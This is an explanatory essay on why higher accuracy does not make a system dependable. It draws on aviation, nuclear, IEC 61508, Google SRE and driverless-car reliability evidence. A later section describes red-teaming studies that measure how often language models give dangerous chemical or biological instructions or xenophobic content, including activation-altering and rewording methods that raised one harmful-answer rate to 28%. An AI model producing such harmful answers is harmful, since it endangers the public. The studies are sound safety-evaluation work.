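# Reliability versus average-case improvement: why higher accuracy may not make a system dependable

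## Accuracy, failure rate and dependability

Reliability is the ability of a system to do its job without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers who design aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors quantify it and set limits that a design has to meet. Researchers who build AI systems mostly report accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right. The two often rise together, but a technique can raise accuracy and still leave a system that nobody should depend on. Whether a system is dependable depends largely on how much harm its remaining failures do, whether they occur together, and whether anyone can notice them in time. It also depends on who chooses the inputs and whether anyone can measure how often the system still fails.

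Suppose a shop has a program that decides refund requests. Its developers test it on 1,000 old requests and it decides 900 correctly, so its accuracy is 90% and its error rate is 10%. Once the program is at work, the shop cares about its failure rate, which is how often it fails in use. The unit depends on the job: per request for the refund program, per mile for a car, per hour for the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. If each request took twenty steps, a rate per step would mislead the shop, because every step is another chance to fail.

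Operators of large computer services measure success in nines. A service that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. A service with four nines can be down for 52.56 minutes a year, or return 250 errors in a day of 2.5 million requests, according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on running such services. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) mentions a US air traffic control system that was required to have an expected downtime of at most three seconds a year, which is about seven nines.

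A program that fails on some input will generally fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. Thomas (2017) argues in *Safety-Critical Systems* that software can still have a failure rate, contrary to what some engineers conclude, because nobody knows when that input will next arrive.

A failure rate applies to a program under a particular operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. If the profile changes, the old rate may no longer apply. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe programs with a hidden maintenance mode in which they stop doing their normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the record of past use contains no such combination. A new customer whose inputs include it, but otherwise match the record, will see failures that never appeared in the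 record. They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

Failures also differ in severity, which is how much harm each one does. Thomas gives the example of a car that often fails to start, which is very unreliable but may be perfectly safe. A system is dependable if people can justifiably trust it to fail no more often, and no more severely, than its use allows. A system may meet that standard without anyone having grounds to say so, in which case it is not dependable under this definition.

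Buyers and sellers of software often confuse three claims. The first, that the new refund program is better than the old one, requires only a comparison on the same cases. The second, that it fails rarely enough, requires a limit derived from the consequences of failure and evidence that the failure rate in real use is below that limit. The third, that it can never pay a customer more than the customer spent, requires a guarantee, which a good test score cannot provide. A guarantee is an argument that, under stated assumptions, a property holds for every input covered by a specification (a precise statement of what the system must do). Here the argument could rest on a few lines of code that block any payment above the purchase price.

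The shop can have any one of these without the others. A better program may still fail far too often, and a program with the payment cap may decide four in ten requests wrongly without ever exceeding the cap.

### What five percentage points buy

A gain of five points sounds like a fixed quantity. In terms of failures it is anything but.

| Accuracy before and after | Errors per 1,000 cases | Cut in errors | Average cases per error |
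|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 400 to 350 | 12.5% | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| 90% to 95% | 100 to 50 | 50% | 10 to 20 |
| 94% to 99% | 60 to 10 | 83% | 17 to 100 |

Someone who works with the system would barely notice the improvement in the top row but would almost certainly notice the one in the bottom row. For the same reason, some gains that look small are very valuable. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than one point but removes nine in ten failures, so a chart of accuracy understates progress near the top of the scale and overstates it lower down. These comparisons don't show whether the system fails rarely enough. At 99% accuracy, a shop with 10,000 requests a day still gets 100 wrong decisions a day.

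Developers seldom find one technique that removes nearly all errors, and more often find several that each remove some. Suppose a system starts with a 10% error rate and each new technique removes 30% of the remaining errors, which would be a respectable result for a research paper. After n techniques, the error rate is 10% × 0.7ⁿ. To reach 0.001%, or one error in 100,000 cases, 0.7ⁿ must fall to one ten-thousandth, which takes 26 techniques (n ≈ 25.8). That is about six and a half techniques for each additional nine of accuracy, meaning each tenfold reduction in errors.

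The gains also shrink with each technique. The first removes three percentage points of error, while the twentieth removes about 34 errors per million cases, too few for a benchmark of a few thousand questions to detect.

Even 26 is optimistic, because it assumes that each technique works as well on the errors left by the others as it would have on the original errors. Experience with ordinary software suggests otherwise. Littlewood cites data that Adams collected from large IBM systems and published in 1984, with faults grouped by how often each would cause a failure. About a third of the faults would each do so roughly once in 5,000 years of running. For the first product in the data, fewer than 2% of the faults account for about two thirds of all failures (a share calculated from the published rates). Testers find and repair the frequent faults first, which leaves many rare faults that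 are hard to find and that each improve reliability only slightly when repaired.

Littlewood also analyses data from the debugging of a command and control system. As testing went on, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds to 1,054, a 3.6-fold increase for nearly 12 times as much accumulated testing. The program got steadily better, but each repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood stresses that nothing in the earlier record limits how much damage the latest repair may have done.

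The IBM figures cannot show whether errors in AI systems follow the same pattern, which has to be tested empirically. Two techniques that each removed 99% of the remaining errors would reduce errors about as much as the twenty-six, provided that errors the first missed were no more likely than others to get past the second. Safeguards that share a weakness do not meet that condition.

### Severity and volume

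Some failures also cost much more than others. Suppose the refund program handles 10,000 requests and fails on 1,000 of them. In 990 cases, it makes a small wrong payment or sends a confused email, which costs the shop $10 to put right. In the other 10, it sends a large sum to a fraudster or exposes customers' records, which costs $100,000 each time. The 990 small failures cost $9,900 in total, and the 10 large ones cost $1,000,000.

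A technique that removes half of the cheap failures raises accuracy from 90% to about 95% and nearly halves the number of errors, but it saves only $4,950 out of $1,009,900, or 0.5%. Removing every cheap failure would raise accuracy to 99.9% and save about 1%. Preventing five of the ten expensive failures would raise accuracy only to 90.05%, a change most evaluators would attribute to noise, but it would cut the cost almost in half.

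Tail risk is the part of total expected harm that comes from rare, severe failures. In this example it is 99% of the total, but the example is invented and its proportions are deliberately extreme. If a service's worst failure does little more harm than its average one, accuracy is a fair guide to harm, and the developers can reasonably go on improving it.

Success rates are harder to rely on for AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions as well as to answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files equally. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still average well. It reports safety separately and treats any decline in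 it as a hard limit. This seems right, though the paper's severity scale is rather flat because the worst violation weighs four times as much as a mild one, while the ratio in the refund example is 10,000 to one.

The number of failures also depends on volume. A service that handles a million requests a month and fails on 0.1% of them produces 1,000 failures a month. If the failure rate halves while the number of requests doubles, it still produces 1,000. Each customer is better off because any given request is less likely to fail, but nothing changes for the people who clean up after failures or who would suffer from a leak of everyone's records. Improving a system makes this more likely, since a better system attracts more use and its owners give it more to do. Similarly, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about once a year among 5,000 machines.

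### Setting the target from the consequences

Thomas calls the acceptable failure rate a social question, which science and engineering cannot answer by themselves. British law, for example, requires whoever creates a risk at work to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It would be plainly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

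IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, gives designers four safety integrity levels, or SILs, to work from. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how to choose one by identifying what could go wrong, estimating how often it would happen and how bad it would be, and working out how far the risk must fall to become tolerable. The required reduction determines the level. If pressure in a chemical vessel would become dangerously high once in 10 years, and the operator and regulator can tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years, the automatic shutdown has to cut the risk by a factor of 500. It may therefore fail on at most one demand in 500, which corresponds to SIL 2.

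The standard uses two scales, depending on how often a safety system is needed. For systems that sit idle until something goes wrong, like the shutdown system, engineers count failures per demand if the system is needed no more than once a year. For systems that are needed more often or work continuously, they count failures per hour. Both scales count only dangerous failures, so they exclude needless plant shutdowns, even though these cost money. In the table, 10⁻⁵ means one in 100,000.

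| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The upper limits match those that Ladkin and Littlewood take from the 2010 edition of the standard, and a manual from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the same per-demand bands. But HSE puts the lowest claimable probability per demand at 10⁻⁶, and Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as requiring less than 10⁻⁵, which is the bottom of the band. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so at a given level a system that works continuously fails dangerously about as often in a year as one that is called on once.

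This is also why a reactor can have a target that looks lax. Littlewood notes that the shutdown software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, while the requirement for aircraft flight control is no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. The reactor rarely needs its protection system, but an aircraft needs its flight controls throughout a flight.

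The US Federal Aviation Administration traces the history of the aviation figure in an appendix to its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s, British officials certifying the Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Because checking that all such faults together stayed under this limit proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

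The limit of one in a billion hours applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all control over the rudder, not to the aircraft as a whole. It is the strictest of four limits, which depend on the severity of the failure. A minor failure condition, which slightly adds to the crew's work, may occur about once in 1,000 hours. A major one may occur about once in 100,000 hours, and a hazardous one, which might kill a few people, once in 10 million. Only catastrophic conditions, which involve multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must meet the limit of one in a billion.

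Thomas quotes the computer scientist John Rushby for a second derivation, based on fleet size. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. With 100 catastrophic failure conditions at 10⁻⁹ per hour each, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life is about one. Modern types have thousands of aircraft, which fly more hours a year and stay in service longer. For 2,000 aircraft on the same schedule, the expected number would be about 20 if every condition occurred at exactly its limit. Regulators have still kept the 10⁻⁹ limit. The FAA explains that the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable, and adds that the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

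The good record owes a lot to rules that don't involve probability. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. They must show this as well as showing that the aircraft fails rarely enough. Manufacturers also may not rely on a calculated 10⁻⁹ when experience indicates that the failure can happen. This caution is reasonable because so low a rate is hard to confirm by testing.

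The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added a rule, effective September 2024, on failures that go unnoticed, such as a failed backup, and become deadly only when a second part fails. Accidents and incidents had shown the need for it. In a worked example from the guidance, one such pair of failures has a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ but still breaks the rule, because the hidden failure would be present with a probability of four in 1,000 and the limit is one in 1,000.

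### When perfect reliability is the wrong target

Google's engineers also consider the consequences of failure, but they reach a very different conclusion. Google's *Introduction* to its approach, site reliability engineering, states that "100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. A user reaches a web service through a laptop, a home network and an internet provider, which together fail much more often than one time in 100,000, so the user cannot tell 99.999% reliability from 100%.

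According to Google, one increase in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one. In its example, a service has revenue of $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising the share of requests that succeed from 99.9% to 99.99% would add 0.09% of that revenue, or $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that.

An error budget is the share of failures that the target permits, equal to one minus the target. A service that must answer 99.999% of its queries in a quarter may fail on 0.001% of them, so a fault that affects 0.0002% of the quarter's queries uses a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new features while budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable. Developers are expected to use the budget. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a running system, so a team that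 never has an outage is probably changing too little. In 2006, the company set a lower target for YouTube than for its business products because the site was growing fast and needed new features more.

This approach works, and it is a fair answer to the view that only a perfect system is dependable. A search service with 99.99% availability fails thousands of people every day, but they can still depend on it because a failed search wastes only a few seconds and they can try again. Google can also count failures as they happen and stop releasing changes when there are too many. However, the $900 calculation gives cost and benefit equal weight, whereas British safety law strongly favours prevention. The calculation also assumes that all requests are worth the same.

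Google's engineers drop that assumption when a fault is severe enough. They compare two faults in an application that stores people's contacts. If some profile pictures failed to load, they would fix the problem promptly while the service kept running. If the application showed one user's private contacts to another, they think it would be right to take the whole service down until they had found the cause and cleaned up.

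## Testing flight-control software for very rare failures

Google can run its services on an error budget because they fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Software that met aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would almost never fail during a test, so its developers would have to infer its reliability from the absence of failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued, mostly with simple arithmetic, that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets this limit.

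### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability p, whatever happened on the other trials. The chance that it gets through N trials without failing is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. To find the largest value that remains reasonably possible, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

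For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after N trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/N. This is called the rule of three. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all N trials. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N. If the program fails once during the test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/N.

The rule works for hours as well as trials. Applied to the FAA's four limits, it gives these test lengths:

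| Severity of the failure condition | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testers could complete the testing in the first two rows and perhaps, with a great deal of money, the third. The testing in the last row would take 1,000 years even for an airline fleet in service with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

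Butler and Finelli used a limit ten times stricter per hour, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that seeing the system fail once would take, on average, 10 billion hours of testing. That is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114,000 years with ten, which is about as many copies as they thought anyone could afford. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

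Software can sometimes run faster in a test than in use, which greatly shortens testing for a slow system. If a system reads one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. At one input a month, they shrink to 16 days. Flight-control software, however, reads ten or more inputs every second, so there is almost no idle time to skip, and checking an answer often takes longer than computing it. Butler and Finelli also found no solution in having separately written programs vote, because testers would then have to show that two versions almost never fail together.

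### Extrapolating from repaired faults

Developers also repair the faults they find. To avoid starting over after each repair, testers can use a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rates of earlier versions and extends it to estimate the latest version's rate.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Over six stages of debugging, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line whose slope shows that each repair divided the failure rate by about four.

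A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second contains 360,000 inputs, so a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight allows 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued that far, developers would reach this level by removing 23 bugs. But they would first have to find them, and the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. Finding that one bug would take 340,000 years of testing at real-time speed. (The rule of three gave the same figure by coincidence.) For the six programs in the data, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The growth model therefore reduces testing time by roughly a factor of three for this program, but testers need a reduction of a hundred thousand times or more.

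The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight across eleven orders of magnitude with no data. Experiments can expose a wrong model only at failure rates high enough to observe, so they cannot show that a model is right at lower rates. Butler and Finelli add that the model that does best at observable rates might do worst at the lower ones.

### Conditions on the count

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the software stays the same and the test inputs match the operational profile. Testers must also notice every failure, and Ladkin and Littlewood include those hidden by another failure, which are easy to leave out of a log.

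The assumption that failures are independent is hard to check. A system may spend some time in a situation that triggers a fault and fail repeatedly until the situation changes. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous demand failed. By their model's formula, a program that fails on 1% of demands, in runs averaging 1,000 failures, would have a nearly 95% chance of getting through 4,600 demands without a failure. Testers who assumed independence would then conclude with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of demands. If its failures really were independent, the program would have almost no chance of passing the same test.

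Because the latest repair may have introduced a new fault, Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the repair. Suppose a developer has 1,000 machines running day and night and patches them every month. Each version runs for a total of about 730,000 hours, so even if it never fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate can't fall below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, however many years the product has been in service.

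This is strict, since most of the old evidence surely still applies after a patch that corrects a spelling mistake on a display. But someone has to show that from the code, and the claim then depends on their analysis as well as on the test.

### From past success to future success

The rule of three is based on the probability of the test results for a given failure rate. Regulators would rather know the probability that the software will keep working, and for that they need some belief about the failure rate before the test begins. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also of City University in London, worked through this Bayesian calculation in 1993.

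If an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates and the program then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). When t equals T, this gives Littlewood's summary that a program that has worked for some period has a 50:50 chance of working for the same period again. After 10,000 hours without failing, a program has a 99.9% chance of getting through the next ten-hour flight, but only an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 hours.

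An assessor who starts out optimistic can claim a higher chance of survival. If the optimism is worth B hours of failure-free operation, the chance becomes (B + T)/(B + T + t). For the program to have an even chance of lasting a billion hours after a 10,000-hour test, B must be 999,990,000, which means that all but one hundred-thousandth of B + T comes from the assessor's prior belief.

### What certifiers judge instead

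Aircraft have relied on software for decades without anyone running such a test. Certifiers examine how the developers wrote and reviewed the requirements, whether they can trace each piece of code to a requirement, and how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. RTCA, which publishes the aviation industry's software guidelines, considered setting numerical limits for software errors in its 1992 edition, DO-178B. It decided against them because it did not trust the available estimation methods enough.

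IEC 61508 has a similar gap. It recommends development methods but does not require developers to demonstrate that their software meets the failure limit for its safety integrity level. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which developers demonstrated this adequately to assessors.

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor's shutdown software shows how assessors reach a reliability figure in practice. They had evidence about the development process, many tests, and the largest automated code analysis attempted up to then, although parts of the code were too complex for it. The tests did not represent real demands, so the rule of three did not apply. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence could not support the original requirement of one failure in 10,000 demands but could support one in 1,000, which was enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the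 whole plant. Testers later ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the scale needed for one in 10,000.

Everyone agrees that good development practice is necessary, but Littlewood objects that it does not yield a numerical estimate of reliability. There is little data on how reliable software turns out to be after a given development process, and even good data would give only an average, around which individual programs would vary. The safety record of modern airliners has borne out the certifiers' claims, but that record did not exist when they made them. Littlewood also points out that equally competent engineers were responsible for the Ariane 5 rocket disaster.

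Having no failure probability for software can also distort a design. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if part C fails or if parts A and B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. A is software, which analysts commonly give an absurdly low figure such as 10⁻³¹, and this makes C look like the weak point. If the evidence for A supports only 10⁻², then A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, so engineers who worked on C improved the wrong part.

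### Where testing can give a number

Ashmore, who works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks engineers give up on measurement too soon. To show with 99% confidence that software fails on no more than one demand in a million, testers need 4.6 million successful tests. The laboratory's test system ran 320 a second on one processor core, so running them all would take about four hours.

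Some programs are small enough to test completely. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and a 32-core machine could try them all in under a day. For software that monitors equipment and shuts it down when something goes wrong, testers may be able to try every input that should cause a shutdown, even if they cannot try all the rest. Testers also need an automatic way to check each output, which may be harder to build than the test itself.

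For software that works continuously, which is the case Butler and Finelli cared about, Ashmore concedes that the same target of one in a million would take 4.6 million hours of testing, and that this "is stretching the bounds of plausibility". The two sides largely agree, since both accept that testing can establish low failure rates for software that answers separate requests quickly, and neither has a way to establish them for flight controls.

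A system's design can support a stronger reliability claim than direct testing alone. A much simpler hard-wired system backs up Sizewell B's shutdown software, which has about 100,000 lines of code. Suppose tests show that the software fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and assessors put the chance that the simple system contains any design fault at 1%. Littlewood pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup would fail on exactly the demands where the software fails. If the chance of a fault in the backup does not depend on whether the software fails, the chance that both fail is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million, which is too low to have been shown by testing the combined system directly.

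### "Proven in use"

Suppliers often argue that customers have already tested the software by using it. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to build a SIL 3 system on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. SIL 3 allows up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so the rule of three requires only 30 million failure-free hours.

An operating system's behaviour depends on what has happened since it started, so one hour of operation is not an independent trial. The only plausible trial is a whole session from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything the system received during the session, including the timing. Such a sequence is very unlikely to occur twice, so the logs cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. The calculation applies only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the logged ones,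 and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone would demonstrate that. Even whole sessions may not be independent, because the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help it generate random numbers, so some data from the last session remains.

These conditions, read literally, would rule out most evidence from the field. The client can probably still learn something from 100 million hours without a failure, but can't turn those hours into a failure rate for a new use. The conditions are easier to meet for software like a reactor's shutdown system, which returns to the same starting state after each demand.

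### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone cannot show that the software is reliable enough, assessors need a disciplined way to add what else they know. Bayesian methods usually require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but few people hold beliefs that detailed. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion about the software after the test.

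Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from the design and the code, that a program fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and needs 99% confidence that it fails on at most one in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above one in 1,000, where an unacceptable program is hardest to detect. After N demands without a failure, the odds that the program is acceptable are 9 × (0.9999/0.999)ᴺ to 1. These odds pass 99 to 1 at about 2,700 demands, compared with 4,600 without the prior belief.

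That is a useful saving for a shutdown system, but testing adds much less for flight controls. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and needs to support a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A million hours without a failure, more than a century on one machine, would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.01%.

The method is also less cautious than its name suggests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the worst prior depends on the evidence, the statistical model and the claim, so a prior that is pessimistic about one claim may not be pessimistic about another. Assessors also still need a basis for the initial 90%. Salako and Zhao extended the method to let assessors include doubts about independence, and found that ignoring those doubts can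 make an assessment extremely optimistic.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. If they record only whether each query passes or fails, they can do little better than the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each query. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. The chance that a query produces the behaviour being tested for is its elicitation probability. Researchers can measure this probability, or a stand-in for it, even on queries that have not yet produced a failure.

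Most of the risk lies in the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, transform them with −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for the worst query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

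The main test used Anthropic models from 2024 and concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. A factor of ten is a loose standard compared with safety integrity levels, where it separates one level from the next, but it is enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release.

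In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because they could compute it in a single step. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. Like a reliability growth model, the method assumes that a trend will continue. Jones and colleagues could at least check this assumption over a range of up to a thousand times, but a real release may be a million times larger than its test. They also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption.

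*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extends the estimate from a single sentence to every harmful answer. It first shows how much checking only one answer per request can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was given 313 harmful requests, its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. Sampling 10,000 answers per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

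To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

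Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. The worst of 25 rewordings of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests still predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, so extrapolation can work when new queries come from the same source. But a change of wording that few people would notice can raise the failure rate two-million-fold, so the assumption about the operational profile is far more fragile here than for a reactor.

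Estimating probabilities as low as those aviation works with is still experimental for language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ in models of one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Of two methods that use the model's internal activations, one tended to overestimate, and it could score better when underestimates were penalised heavily. The other was usually better when overestimates and underestimates were treated alike. For catastrophic failures, an evaluator should probably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

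Importance sampling also needs an altered model whose failures resemble the original's, since a poor match makes the estimates noisy. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods produce such a match. They drew a billion responses from a small model, enough to collect genuine examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000, and compared them with each method's examples. Special prompts and altered activations took little computing, but adding more did not make their examples representative. Training the model on genuine examples produced the closest match, but collecting those examples requires the sampling that the other methods are meant to avoid.

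## Driverless cars and the rare crash

Andrej Karpathy, who led development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, describes that work as a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes the same amount of work. By Karpathy's rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

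In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, took Karpathy for a demonstration drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought a product was close, but it took many more years. A single perfect drive is weak evidence of reliability, since even a car that fails on half its drives has a 50% chance of producing one.

Karpathy's march of nines is a rule of thumb, and he did not say whether the nines count drives, miles or decisions. The rule may also be optimistic. It assumes that equal amounts of work keep removing the same share of the remaining failures, as in the earlier example of 26 techniques, but the trend in Littlewood's debugging data implies that a full nine would take about 90 times as much testing.

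### How reliable human drivers are

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the US road death rate in 2013 as 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Suppose that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and that each death results from one bad decision. Then about one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which gives human drivers ten nines of reliability.

Both assumptions are guesses. There is no agreed way to count decisions, and many deaths follow from several mistakes by different people. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Most bad decisions kill nobody, because another driver brakes or a seat belt holds. Drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. If each crash counts as a failure, the same arithmetic gives drivers a little under eight nines of reliability.

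The calculation is useful mainly for showing that 99.9% accuracy on test images is far from enough for safe driving. It doesn't set a fair target for each output of a car's software, because the software can correct most of its errors a fraction of a second later. Crashes per mile, grouped by severity, are a better way to compare driverless cars with human drivers, since both have crashes.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it a lower standard than it sounds. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes and distraction to 10%. A sober, attentive driver is therefore much safer than the average one, so a car could be safer than average and still be less safe than that driver.

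### The miles needed to prove it

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence, and the last row also allows for a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement.

| What the test has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
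| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are safer than human drivers, if they are 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009.

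Halving the safety improvement more than quadruples the test miles needed to demonstrate it, so a car that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion. These figures are also based on a fixed human death rate, although the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before driverless cars were released, that they were safe. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

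Since then, Waymo has collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers. Developers commonly release a new driverless car on a small scale and expand if nothing alarming happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and regard it as inevitable. They propose a form of conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk while the fleet grows. Early passengers and the people around them still bear any risk the evidence has not yet ruled out.

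### Waymo's record

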